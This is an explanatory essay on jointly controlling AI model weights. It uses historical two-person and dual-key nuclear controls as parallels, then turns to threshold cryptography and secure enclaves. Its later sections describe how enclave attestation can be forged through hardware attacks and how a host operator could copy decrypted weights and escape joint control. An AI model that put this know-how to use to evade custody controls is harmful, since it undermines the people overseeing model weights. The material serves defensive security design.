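On 18 June 2013, less than two weeks after the first newspaper stories, NSA director Keith Alexander told Congress that the agency was working on a two-person rule for administrators and on ways to block people from removing data. The House Intelligence Committee's transcript, *Disclosure of National Security Agency Surveillance Programs* (2013), records the exchange. Alexander soon announced that the rule was in place. Administrators would need another administrator present to reach or move key information, and server rooms would be locked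 and open only to teams of two. But a report quoted in Schneier's *NSA Implements Two-Man Control for Sysadmins* noted that the agency had some 15,000 sites to fix, and Alexander said this would take time.

Three years later, the Department of Defense Inspector General reviewed seven of the agency's 40 post-Snowden security projects, visiting four sites between January and July 2016. The auditors judged that two-person control of data centres and machine rooms was only partly in place. At three of the sites, in Texas, Utah and North Carolina, they found server racks and other sensitive equipment unlocked. The agency also had no guidance on managing the keys.

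Before the leaks, the NSA did not even know how many people had privileged access to its systems. It had kept the list by hand in a spreadsheet and no longer had it when the auditors asked. To reduce the number of privileged users, the agency began by revoking some users' access and making them reapply. The number then rose steadily, yet the agency reported the project as complete. The Inspector General concluded that the NSA had marked projects as finished when it had made only partial progress or missed their purpose.

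The audit is better evidence than most accounts of security failures because the auditors tested equipment on site and compared what they found with what the agency had reported. However, four hand-picked sites can't give a failure rate for the whole agency, and censors removed many of the numbers before publication. The NSA accepted the recommendations but said it had made extensive progress in a short time, and argued that it could never remove all insider risk.

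The NSA's inspector general reported in July 2018 that the agency had still not implemented its plans for multi-person access to data centres and equipment rooms, according to a Daily Beast article reposted on the Interesting People mailing list. Defense One (2019) described a further report a year later with the same complaint.

Even complete control of the server rooms would have solved only part of the problem Snowden exposed. A second person in the room can see someone plug in a drive, but can't see someone download files from a desk in another building. Controlling those downloads requires limits in the software, which is why Alexander's original promise covered moving information as well as entering server rooms. AI companies also need to guard against both physical access and remote downloads.

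Sagan warns that safeguards can encourage people to take more risks, an effect he calls overcompensation. An agency that believes it has a two-person rule may give more people powerful accounts or monitor those accounts less. There is no proof that this happened at the NSA, but by reporting the work as complete, the agency gave Congress a reason to worry less before the protection existed. McNamara's confidence in the Minuteman locks was a similar mistake, and it lasted for decades.

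### When a second person refused

A second person can't prevent much if the organisation punishes refusal. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training to be a Minuteman missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order was lawful and came from a sane president. The Air Force removed him from the course, arguing that missile officers did not need to know the answer. He had to leave the service after two years of appeals.

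An enemy is less likely to attack a country whose retaliation is certain, and officers who debate launch orders make retaliation less certain. Air Force Global Strike Command says its reliability screening tries to exclude both people who might launch without an order and people who might refuse to launch when ordered. The second officer is therefore a check on the first officer and on forged orders but, by design, not on the president. A company that trains its approvers to process every properly completed request has made the same choice, perhaps unintentionally.

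The best-known refusal in a nuclear crisis is weak evidence for formal two-person control, because accounts of it conflict. On 27 October 1962, American warships were dropping small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine, B-59, to surface near Cuba. One officer aboard later recalled that the exhausted captain ordered the crew to ready a nuclear torpedo, and that Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer on the submarine, helped talk him out of it. Many retellings add that the rules required Arkhipov's consent. Other Soviet submariners have disputed both the order and the rule.

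In a much better documented refusal, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), declined to approve thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The American company Richardson-Merrell needed the FDA's agreement to sell the drug, and applied in September 1960. Under the law of the time, approval would follow automatically after 60 days unless the agency objected. Kelsey thought the safety evidence inadequate and kept returning the application as incomplete, which restarted the 60 days each time. The company complained to her superiors, who supported her.

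In November 1961, doctors in Germany and Australia linked thalidomide to severe birth defects, and the drug company Merrell withdrew its US application the following March. The drug harmed more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but only a small number in the United States, where the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey had blocked its sale. Some of the US cases occurred because Merrell had given tablets to more than 1,000 doctors as a trial, which did not require the FDA's consent.

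It is hard to say how often two-person rules succeed, because most refusals are routine and get no press coverage. For example, an approver turns down a request and the engineer submits a narrower one. Someone planning a theft may also give up after learning that a colleague would have to agree, which leaves no record. A list of famous failures therefore makes two-person rules look worse than they are.

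Secrecy can keep failures out of the public record. Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013, which became public only after a freedom-of-information request. The incidents included intentional breaches of safety rules as well as ordinary equipment faults. Nobody can calculate a failure rate from the list without knowing how many times crews handled weapons correctly. These cases therefore help explain how two-person rules fail but give little indication of how often they do.

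### When a second approver adds protection

A second approver helps most when they control something the first person can't access. The Minuteman lock became a real obstacle once the code came from outside the bunker. At Ronin, Sky Mavis could already produce the DAO's signature, so the DAO's key added no protection. An AI company can test its safeguards by having its most powerful administrator try to complete a restricted action alone, in a controlled exercise. Any permission to sign for someone else should expire automatically.

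The approver also needs an independent view of the action. For a request to copy weights, a separate device running another supplier's software could show which files will be copied, where they will go and whether any approval rule will change. The approver should have to check those details personally, even if three colleagues have already signed.

Approvers must be able to refuse without losing their careers. Kelsey had the expertise to judge the application, did not work for the applicant, and had superiors who stood by her decision. Hering had none of that support. An approver inside an AI company could get some of it by reporting to a manager outside the project and having a guaranteed way to reach the board.

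Finally, somebody has to check whether the approvers are paying attention. A company could mix harmless but improper requests with real ones, much as Anthropic has staged attacks to test its AI monitor. If an approver misses 10% of bad requests, 20 staged requests have about an 88% chance of exposing at least one miss. Managers should use the results to fix the process before punishing anyone, because the officers at Malmstrom learned to cheat when their commanders demanded perfect scores.

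## Dual-key control of nuclear weapons

From 1959 to 1963, Britain and the United States kept sixty Thor nuclear missiles in eastern England that could reach the Soviet Union. Firing one was supposed to require an officer from each country. This arrangement, known as dual key, applied the two-person rule to governments, and it is an obvious precedent for two states that want joint control of an AI system.

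### The Thor missiles

Britain owned the missiles and Royal Air Force (RAF) crews ran the launch sites, but the warheads belonged to the United States and stayed in the custody of American officers. Each warhead was about a hundred times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. *The Other Other Missiles of October* (Twigge and Scott, 2000) reconstructs how this worked from declassified files and the memories of RAF officers.

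The British and American governments agreed in February 1958 that any launch would be "a matter for joint decision". Britain's Labour opposition was already complaining that the government had too little control over American nuclear operations in the country. The keys were meant to physically enforce the joint-decision rule.

A launch required two orders, an American one sent from Strategic Air Command through an American headquarters in Britain and a British one sent from the Air Ministry through RAF Bomber Command. The RAF crew then ran a 15-minute countdown, which they could pause eight or two minutes before launch. They checked the targeting data, raised the missile, fuelled it and switched it to internal power. In the last phase, once the crew had authenticated the launch codes, the two officers turned their keys. The British key launched the missile and the American key armed the warhead.

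The British key launched the missile, and the American key armed its warhead. If the system worked as designed, neither country alone could have launched the missile with an armed warhead.

### What each side could do alone

Britain could take many steps on its own short of firing the missiles. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the head of Bomber Command, Sir Kenneth Cross, put 59 of the 60 missiles at 15 minutes' readiness, apparently without consulting the Americans. He knew that the American officers on site would report the change.

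The American veto was probably the weaker of the two. Only one American took part in each launch, so Twigge and Scott think it virtually inconceivable that the United States could have overridden the British. They are less sure that the American key would have stopped a British crew from arming a missile. In 1960 an RAF launch officer accidentally armed one by leaning on the American key switch, and engineers then corrected the fault in every missile. Another launch officer recalled that looking for ways round the dual key was "a game we all played", apparently to improve the system.

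The original plan would have given the Americans firmer control of the warheads by storing them away from the missiles. Fitting them would have taken 24 hours if they were kept at the main bases, or 57 hours if they were kept in a central store. But British intelligence expected only 24 hours' warning of a Soviet attack, and in May 1960 the warheads were permanently fitted to the missiles. The US secretary of state, Christian Herter, was warned that under this arrangement, if holding one of two keys gave the United States exclusive possession of a warhead, Britain could claim exclusive possession on the same grounds.

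The key also gave Britain little influence over the crisis itself. President Kennedy promised to speak to the prime minister, Harold Macmillan, before doing anything drastic, but the Foreign Office's top official advised that this did not mean Britain would be consulted. Macmillan offered to immobilise the Thors to help the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, save face, but there is no sign that Kennedy was interested. The United States had about 5,000 warheads that could strike the Soviet Union, while Britain's key applied to 60 missiles.

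Britain also paid for its veto over Thor. In 1983 a member of the House of Lords asked what a similar arrangement would cost for the American cruise missiles then due to arrive in Britain. The government replied that Britain had owned and manned Thor and borne nearly all the cost, and estimated the price of supplying 160 cruise missiles (Hansard, 1983).

### The Jupiters in Italy and Turkey

The United States made similar arrangements for 30 Jupiter missiles in Italy and 15 in Turkey. Bernstein's *Cuban Missile Crisis* describes the October 1959 agreement with Turkey, under which Turkey would own the missiles but not the warheads. Thor was under the joint control of two governments, but the Jupiters were under NATO's Supreme Allied Commander Europe, an American general. He needed the agreement of both the American and host governments to launch.

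Few people seem to have understood dual-key control well. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, Macmillan's private secretary had to ask the White House whether Turks or Americans manned the missiles in Turkey. Kennedy and his advisers worried that someone might fire them without permission. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents, notes that the United States always had formal custody of its weapons in Turkey, but that it was sometimes unclear who really controlled them.

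Kennedy ended the Cuban Missile Crisis partly by secretly agreeing to remove the Jupiters. According to an Archive account republished by Portside, only nine American officials knew of the deal, and the US Air Force, which began dismantling the missiles in April 1963, was not told. Turkey's key let it block a launch but gave it no part in the negotiation over the missiles' future.

### What Congress found in 1960

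The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw nuclear weapons for Congress, sent members to inspect NATO bases in November and December 1960. NATO had recently begun keeping some allied aircraft on alert with American nuclear bombs on board. American law barred foreign governments from possessing these weapons, and the committee doubted that the alert procedures complied.

Chet Holifield, who led the inspection, told a closed committee hearing in September 1962 that the United States had, for practical purposes, handed the weapons to friendly nations and kept "just a token custody". He was particularly worried about unstable governments, sabotage and a "Colonel's Revolt", in which officers of an allied army might seize the weapons.

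Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who travelled with the committee, recalled finding a loaded aircraft on a German runway with a foreign pilot in the cockpit (Arms Control Wonk, *Greetings from Los Alamos*). The only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. Agnew asked the sentry what he would do if the pilot tried to take off. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb.

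Agnew told this story decades later, and some details are hazy. Holifield's testimony is better evidence because he was speaking in secret, within two years of the visit, to General Lyman Lemnitzer, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who did not dispute it.

The new Kennedy administration stopped sending weapons for use by allied forces while it studied the problem. By 1 May 1962 it had decided to resume, and officials explained the decision to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that day (*White House Briefing For Joint Committee On Atomic Energy*, 1962).

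### Coded locks

During the inspection, Agnew had suggested an electronic lock with a master control in American hands. On 6 June 1962, Kennedy ordered such locks, now called permissive action links, for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO, including those of American units. The White House issued the order as *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), along with a technical review by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The programme was to cost about $23 million and finish by August 1964.

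A permissive action link keeps a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. For most bombs and longer-range missiles, Wiesner described an electromechanical lock inside the weapon. Some bombs were hard to refit, so they would get a combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which the bomb needed to go off. Custodians would keep the plugs in safes designed to destroy their contents.

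With such a lock, anyone who stole a bomb, such as a pilot who got past the sentry, could not use it without a code that somebody else held. Wiesner pointed out that any level of command could hold the code, even the American officer standing next to the weapon, but that giving it to that officer would leave control much as it was before. Strategic Air Command later left the Minuteman code in the launch bunkers, which had the same effect.

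Keeping the code at a distant headquarters makes the lock stronger, but the weapon may be useless if the telephone lines fail. Lemnitzer told the committee that the United States could in effect disarm itself this way. Holifield agreed that locks on weapons aboard American ships were unnecessary, and thought the administration had gone further than his committee intended.

Wiesner listed four things a lock might do, in rising order of difficulty:

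1. stop a disturbed individual;
2. meet the legal and political requirements of American control;
3. stop American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or in battle;
4. make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign power that seized it.

He expected the 1962 equipment to do well on the first and to deter the third. The fourth would need further development, so that a weapon would destroy itself if anyone tried to bypass the lock. Later designs encrypt information that the weapon needs to detonate properly, and some disable the weapon after tampering. But even if the lock were perfect, a state with the right laboratories could take the weapon apart and use the plutonium or uranium in a bomb of its own.

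### The Multilateral Force

American officials had also considered giving the weapons to NATO as a whole. A 1958 policy paper, quoted in the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, raised the idea of a NATO authority that would hold the warheads and control their use. By 1963 this had become the Multilateral Force, a planned fleet of 25 surface ships carrying 200 Polaris missiles. The members would own the fleet jointly, and each ship would have a crew from several countries so that no country could take the missiles for itself. In *Rationale Behind the Jupiter Decision*, a document from that year, American officials presented the removal of the Jupiters as a step towards such a force, in which Turkey and Italy would take part.

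The hardest question was who could vote to fire. The American plan required the United States and the other main participants to agree before firing. West Germany, which expected to pay one of the largest shares, hoped that majority voting would eventually replace unanimity. American officials hinted that they might reconsider their own veto if western Europe became a political union, but Congress would have had to change the law before they could give it up.

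Neither unanimity nor majority voting was attractive. Suppose the force had eight members, and each was 90% likely to approve retaliation after a real attack. If their decisions were independent, the chance that all eight would approve was only 43%, which might not deter anyone. Unanimity also offered the Europeans an expensive veto over only a small part of the American arsenal, since the United States kept thousands of weapons outside the force. With majority voting, five members could start a nuclear war that the United States had voted against.

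France wanted its own weapons and refused to join the shared nuclear force that the United States had proposed. The Soviet Union objected to any German share in nuclear weapons and made this an obstacle to a non-proliferation treaty. Britain's new Labour government proposed a different force in late 1964, and that December President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to accept the American plan. The plan lapsed over the next two years. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 then barred nuclear powers from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone.

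### NATO nuclear sharing in 2026

NATO founded its Nuclear Planning Group in 1966 instead of creating a shared nuclear force, and every member except France now belongs to it. The group discusses nuclear policy, plans and exercises, but *No Annihilation Without Representation*, a study of NATO's Cold War debates, found that the alliance deliberately kept the procedure for deciding on nuclear use vague. NATO wanted to consult the non-nuclear members without giving them a veto that would make the deterrent less believable.

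*United States nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) estimates that about 100 American bombs were at European air bases in February 2026. The Aviationist (2026) lists the hosts as Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Turkey and the United Kingdom. All except the United Kingdom also have their own aircraft certified to deliver the bombs, though Turkey has only a reserve role, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plans Review of Force Posture in Europe*. The bombs are now stored in vaults beneath the aircraft shelters, according to Army Recognition, rather than on loaded aircraft as in 1960. In June 2026 the United States was reportedly discussing expanding these arrangements with Poland and the Baltic states.

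NATO (2026) describes American control and custody of the bombs as "absolute". In a war, the American president would have to release them and the host government would have to send its pilots. Either could refuse. NATO considers these arrangements consistent with the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they existed before the treaty and its negotiators took them into account. Critics reply that an allied pilot who takes off with an American bomb has received control of it, even if it formally remains under American control.

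A host country's veto therefore doesn't give it the power to use the weapons. Germany can keep its own aircraft on the ground, but it can't drop an American bomb without American consent. It also can't stop the United States from using submarine-launched missiles instead, and the bombs in Europe are fewer than 6% of the roughly 1,770 deployed US warheads. This kind of veto suits a country that mainly wants to avoid taking part in a nuclear attack. It is much less useful to a country that wants to prevent one, or to be sure of a nuclear response if it is attacked.

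### Warheads and weights

The comparison with AI is weakest on copying. An American custodian could count the warheads and know that none had been stolen if all sixty were there, but a thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would take less than 14 minutes to send over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection. Copying a warhead requires plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few countries can make.

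Weights are more like a weapon's design than the weapon itself. Holifield's committee worried about designs too, and opposed giving France the plans of advanced American submarines, partly because nobody knew who would govern after Charles de Gaulle. The United States couldn't have taken back the plans as it could the Jupiters. A bomb design is useless without nuclear material, whereas weights need only suitable computers. Joint custody of weights therefore has to start before any copy leaves protected machines. After that, the computers may be the only physical thing left to control.

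Encryption can protect model weights better than the locks of 1962 protected bombs, because a thief without the key can't use the file, however long they keep it. But the computer has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and a copy taken then is unprotected. Delaying a thief also helps less with weights than with bombs. A lock that holds for a week may give soldiers time to recover a stolen bomb, but nobody can be sure of recovering every copy of a file.

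Storing warheads and missiles separately, as the first Thor plan proposed, is harder to imitate with AI. The warheads were mounted on the missiles because commanders wanted them ready within minutes. A company that serves customers all day has to keep its model weights loaded all day, so its situation is closer to that of the nuclear-armed aircraft that alarmed Congress.

Thor's officers would have turned their keys once, for an act that nobody could undo. An AI system may handle millions of requests a day for months, so keyholders who consent on the first day know little about what it will be doing on the hundredth. They could make their consent expire. Unlike a launched missile, a running AI system can be stopped, and the keyholders could do this by declining to renew, provided the system can't run without their consent. The renewal interval is hard to choose. Hourly renewal would mean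 8,760 decisions a year, which any keyholder would soon automate. Weekly renewal would mean 52, few enough to consider properly, but someone could misuse the system for up to seven days before the next decision.

A warhead stays the same while an ally holds it, but whoever holds a model's weights can change them. Further training could turn a model approved for medical research into a hacking tool. Consent should therefore cover one exact version, identified by a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file that differs if even one weight changes. The other keyholders can use the hash to detect a change only if they can check which file is running. They would also need the right to approve training, which has no real equivalent in the Thor agreement.

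Other lessons carry over with little change. It is better to give the keyholders different parts of the system, as Thor did, than two copies of the same password. For example, one state could control the computers and another the decryption key. Each should be free to look for ways round the other's control, as the RAF officers did, and to insist that any weaknesses be fixed. They should agree on where to keep the codes before an emergency arises, because everyone will then want them close at hand.

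A dual-key arrangement restricts only the systems it covers. Britain could veto the launch of the 60 missiles under the agreement, but the Americans had many others. A state that shares control of one AI model will have the same problem if its partner can run a similar model somewhere else.

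## Threshold keys that unlock model weights

Two states that distrust each other could encrypt a jointly owned model and split the key between them so that neither could decrypt it alone. The cryptography for this is decades old and works well, but the difficulty starts when someone decrypts the model to run it.

### Encrypting the weights

Encryption scrambles a file with a key, which is a long random number, so that the file is useless to anyone without the key. A typical key is 256 bits (32 bytes) long, so a thief trying to guess it would face about 10⁷⁷ possibilities. A trillion weights stored at one byte each fill a terabyte, and a single 32-byte key can control access to all of them.

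A company usually encrypts the weights with one key, encrypts that key with a second one, and keeps the second in a separate key-management service. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, describes how an intruder who takes over an administrator's login can edit the access policy and decrypt the weights if the service runs in the developer's own cloud account. Splitting the key among several parties prevents any single administrator from decrypting the weights.

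Splitting the key doesn't help if someone has an unencrypted copy of the weights, and the developer normally has one when training ends. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying the unencrypted copy as soon as the encrypted one is ready, or training the model inside protected hardware so that even the developer never has one. Rival keyholders should prefer the second option, because nobody can prove they have deleted every copy of a file.

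### Splitting the key

Cutting a key in half is a poor way to split it, because each person then knows half the digits, and losing either half loses the key. Physical locks are also a poor model. Shamir's "How to Share a Secret" opens with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

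Shamir's secret sharing gives each person a single number instead. In a 2-of-3 scheme, the secret is the height at which a line crosses the vertical axis. Someone picks the line's slope at random and gives each keyholder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line, but one point doesn't, because countless lines pass through it.

Suppose the secret is 7 and the random slope is 5, so the line is f(x) = 7 + 5x. The arithmetic is modulo 17, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three shares are:

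- f(1) = 12
- f(2) = 17, which leaves 0
- f(3) = 22, which leaves 5

The first and third keyholders can recover the secret from their points, (1, 12) and (3, 5). The height changes by 5 − 12 = −7, or 10 modulo 17, over two steps, so the slope is 10 / 2 = 5. The secret is the height one step back from the first point, 12 − 5 = 7.

Without another share, the first keyholder knows only that the secret plus the slope equals 12, modulo 17. If the secret were 0, the slope would be 12. If it were 1, the slope would be 11, and if it were 13, the slope would be 16. Each possible secret fits exactly one slope, and all 17 slopes were equally likely, so all 17 secrets remain equally likely. No amount of computing power can narrow them down. The scheme uses remainders because with ordinary positive numbers, a share of 12 would reveal that the secret was less than 12.

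A real scheme replaces 17 with a prime number bigger than any possible key. Higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. For example, three points determine a parabola, so a parabola gives a 3-of-n scheme.

The same mathematics makes lost shares dangerous. If two of the three keyholders lose their shares, the weights cannot be recovered unless somebody has another copy, which the scheme is meant to prevent.

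### Using a key that nobody holds

In the simple version of Shamir's scheme, whoever creates the secret and deals out the shares knows the secret. The shares must also be combined on a machine before the secret can be used. Shamir imagined a cheque-signing device that reads three executives' cards, rebuilds the company's signing key and then destroys it. Anyone who altered the device to keep the key could then sign cheques alone. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) describes any party with access to the whole key as a point of failure and invites proposals for methods that never assemble the key.

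Distributed key generation removes the dealer. Each of three keyholders secretly chooses a line and gives every keyholder one point on it. Suppose they choose 2 + x, 4 + 3x and 1 + x. The first keyholder gets the heights at x = 1, which are 3, 7 and 2, and adds them to make 12. The second gets 4, 10 and 3, which add up to 17, or 0 modulo 17. The third gets 5, 13 and 4, which add up to 22, or 5 modulo 17. These are the same shares as before because the three lines add up to 7 + 5x, but nobody has calculated the secret, 7. Real protocols also include checks to catch a keyholder who gives out inconsistent points.

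The keyholders can then use the key without rebuilding it. In the example, ten times the first share plus eight times the third is 10 × 12 + 8 × 5 = 160, which leaves 7 modulo 17. Because the secret is a sum of two parts, each keyholder can do part of a calculation separately. To multiply the secret by 4, the first keyholder works out 10 × 12 × 4, which leaves 4, and the third works out 8 × 5 × 4, which leaves 7. These add up to 11, the same as 7 × 4 modulo 17.

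Plain multiplication would be unsafe, because anyone who saw a keyholder's result could work backwards to the share. Real systems use operations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. In threshold decryption, each keyholder uses such an operation to compute a partial result, and any k partial results can be combined to decrypt the message. For a model, the message would be the small key that encrypts the weights.

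A threshold signature uses similar mathematics to produce an approval. *RFC 9591* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues) specifies a protocol called FROST, in which enough keyholders exchange two rounds of messages to create one signature that a machine can check against a single public key. Signatures suit instructions such as "run this version until Friday", but they restrain only a machine built to reject unsigned instructions. Withholding decryption shares works even against someone who ignores instructions, unless they have already decrypted the file.

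NIST has not yet standardised any of these schemes. By October 2026, NIST (2026) had listed 60 preliminary proposals, with full submissions still to come. Many are designed to resist quantum computers. This matters for weights because a thief could keep an encrypted file for years until a quantum computer could break the encryption.

### The first user can keep a copy

A threshold key protects stored weights, but a computer needs them unencrypted to run the model. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, methods for computing on encrypted data are not yet practical for large models.

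Suppose three of five governments approve a week of medical research at a data centre in one member's territory. On the first afternoon, the operators could copy the decrypted weights, or just the 32-byte key that opens the file. The other governments could withhold their shares the following week, but the operators would no longer need those shares. The member hosting the data centre could then run the model alone, and the rest might never find out. *OML* (Cheng, 2025) proposes a way to distribute models while their owners keep control, but it accepts that nobody can take access back once a host has the weights.

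The central weakness of threshold keys is that the keyholders share control over only the first decryption. After that, they depend on whoever runs the computer.

### Releasing shares to an enclave

The usual remedy is to give the shares to a sealed program that the operator can't look inside. A secure enclave is a protected part of a processor that hides its memory even from the machine's own operating system, and disables the debugging tools that would normally show what a program is doing. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software is running. With several keyholders, the procedure would go roughly as follows:

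1. The keyholders agree on a program that loads the model and answers requests. Each of them inspects the source code, compiles it and computes the hash of the result.
2. The operator starts the program in an enclave. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one public and one private, and the hardware signs a statement containing the program's hash and the public key.
3. Each keyholder checks that the signature traces back to the chipmaker, that the hash is the agreed one, and that the statement is new and not a recording of an old one.
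4. Each keyholder encrypts their share with the enclave's public key, so that only the enclave can read it.
5. Once the enclave has k shares, it rebuilds the key, decrypts the weights and starts answering requests. The weights stay inside.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that whoever controls the program's compilation could add a function that leaks the weights, even if everyone had approved the source code. If the process is fully reproducible, each keyholder can compile the program separately and compare the results.

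The enclave rebuilds the key in one place, so the protection depends on the enclave staying secure. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with the same basic structure, built by the blockchain company Eigen Labs. Several services each hold a share of a key and release it only to an enclave that proves it is running approved code. That key protects users' prompts and the model's answers rather than model weights, and the design also assumes that the enclaves are secure.

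### A demonstration with one custodian

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, and the start-up Mithril Security built a working demonstration of part of this idea. The institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a custodian with a valuable model and a borrower who wants to run it on the borrower's premises. The custodian doesn't trust the borrower with the weights.

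In Mithril Security's *Technical collaboration with the Future of Life Institute*, the custodian ships the borrower a server with an Intel enclave and no model on it. The enclave sends its attestation to the custodian's server, which checks it and then sends the model over an encrypted connection. Before running each query, the enclave checks with the custodian's server that the borrower has not used up its fixed query budget. If the custodian turns that server off, the enclave rejects all further queries.

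The demonstration showed that existing hardware could let someone use a model without seeing its weights, and let the owner cut off their access remotely. However, it used COVIDNet, a small medical-imaging model, on an ordinary processor. The Future of Life Institute said the system was not necessarily ready for real use because of its speed and some hardware attacks that still had to be addressed.

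It also didn't test joint control, because the custodian had the original weights and could run the model, extend the borrower's budget or end the service without asking anyone. A group of keyholders would have to replace the custodian's server with one that required k approvals, and make sure no member still had the original weights.

The institute suggested that the United States could lease advanced models to its allies in this way. The machine would then be in the ally's own building, where it is most exposed to attack.

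### Attacks on enclaves

In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the leading chipmakers' enclaves at low cost by observing or interfering with the data that passes between the processor and its memory. SecurityWeek reported that two of the attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked only with an older type of memory, but a third, TEE.fail, worked with the current type.

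Earlier work had estimated that the equipment for such an attack would cost around $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) did it for under $1,000 with second-hand parts. They extracted a secret key from a fully updated Intel machine that underpins its attestations, which let them forge a statement that software was running in an enclave when it wasn't. They also passed Nvidia's attestation check while running AI software with no protection, and recovered secret keys from a protected program on one of AMD's newest server processors.

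An attacker needs control of the operating system as well as access to the hardware, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). That is an obstacle for someone who breaks into a data centre, but the owner already has both.

Intel and AMD published advisories but consider these attacks outside the scope of their enclaves' protections. SC Media reported that neither company planned to issue a fix. Intel also indicated that it couldn't change the memory encryption on existing chips with an update. The weakness comes partly from a trade-off between encryption strength and memory size. Intel's earlier enclaves for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes of memory. The server versions can protect a terabyte, and a frontier model needs the larger size.

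Attackers don't always need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software-only attack that exposed a root secret in an older generation of AMD server chips.

A forged attestation is more dangerous to joint control than a stolen share, because all five keyholders could check the same chipmaker's signature, find nothing wrong and release their shares to an ordinary computer that keeps the weights.

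One response is to check who has the machine as well as what it is running. Sakurai (2026) considers it unrealistic to wait for a hardware fix this year. *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai's paper, proposes that the organisation running a machine sign a certificate for its processor's unique identification number. Checking the certificate took less than 10 milliseconds in tests. Intel and AMD have similar schemes for their own chips.

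This would help a customer who trusts a large cloud company and wants to be sure the machine is in that company's data centre. It wouldn't protect anyone from the cloud company itself, a threat Sakurai leaves out of scope. Rival keyholders would need to approve a list of specific processors and guard them together, much as American officers stayed with the Thor warheads on British bases.

### Encrypted AI chips in 2026

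Large models run mainly on AI chips, so the protection has to cover those chips and the links between them. Nvidia's current chips can do this with little loss of speed. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same work with the protection on and off on a server with eight B200 chips. With it on, well-configured systems answered requests about 1–3% more slowly, and training slowed by 10–13%. Poor configuration could increase the slowdown to 30–40%.

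These figures come from Confidential.ai, which works on the technology, but the comparison was careful, with both versions running on the same machine. It covered a single server, so it can't show how much the technology would slow a training run across thousands of them. It also measured only speed and did not test security.

The security is less advanced. Thiergart and colleagues point out that Blackwell, the Nvidia chip generation that includes the B200, depends on an enclave in the server's ordinary processor to isolate its memory and verify code. The TEE.fail attack broke that kind of enclave. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that can block the host computer's access on their own and resist physical tampering, but they warn that chipmakers need years to develop such features.

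Companies already sell encrypted inference, in which a model answers requests inside protected hardware. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* describes one such product, which relies on a single Intel service to check attestations. This is convenient for an ordinary customer, but rival governments would be unwise to accept it, because whoever controlled the service could vouch for a fake enclave to all of them at once.

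Attestation that several parties check for themselves is still mostly at the research stage. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a design in which several parties submit private data to one model. The hardware signs hashes of the weights, the inputs, the fixed instructions and the output, so each party can confirm that the agreed model used exactly the data they submitted. The design protects the parties' data from one another, but keyholders could use the same kind of evidence to check which model an enclave was running.

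### What to check before signing

Keyholders have to make their checks before they release their shares, because they can't take the shares back. They also need to see the request on equipment they trust, which Bybit's signers did not do.

The keyholders should examine the software first. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to AMD's enclaves, stresses that attestation identifies the code but doesn't show that it is correct. A program with a hidden export function would pass attestation. The keyholders' engineers should look for every way the weights or the key could leak, including through error logs and backups, and check whether the operator can change any settings after the program starts.

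The hash of the weights identifies the model version, but operators often compress a model to reduce the cost of running it, and this changes the hash. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a system for running safety tests on confidential models in which the enclave compresses the model itself and signs both hashes together. Keyholders could use the same method to confirm that a compressed model came from the one they approved. They should also check the hash of the model's standing instructions.

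A machine can't verify the purpose, but it can enforce limits that the keyholders approve, such as who may send requests, how many they may send and which tools the model may use. The program should also be unable to train the model further unless the keyholders separately approve it.

Finally, the keyholders must decide how long their approval lasts and make sure the program enforces that limit. An enclave that already has the key won't stop if they withhold their shares the following week. The program should shut down unless it receives a new threshold signature before the approval expires, and it should never save the key, so that restarting it requires new shares. It shouldn't rely on the operator's clock, because the operator could turn the clock back. If each weekly signature also allowed only 100,000 requests, an operator who turned the clock back would still run out of requests.

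## Running and training a model that no party holds whole

The holders of a threshold key control the model's weights only until a machine decrypts them. Joint control would be stronger if no machine ever had the whole model in usable form, so that every party had to take part in each answer and each training step. Multi-party computation aims to do this by splitting each number in the model into random-looking shares. Homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on numbers that stay encrypted. Model splitting gives different layers of the network to different parties. It is far faster than the cryptographic methods, but nobody has proved that the parties can't rebuild the layers they lack.

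### Multi-party computation

Suppose Alice and Bob jointly own a model, and one of its weights is 7. They work modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. Alice has the random number 62 and Bob has 45, which add up to 107, or 7 modulo 100. As with Shamir's shares, neither of them can learn anything about the weight from one number alone. Cryptographers call this additive secret sharing. Recovering the weight requires every share, so each party has a veto.

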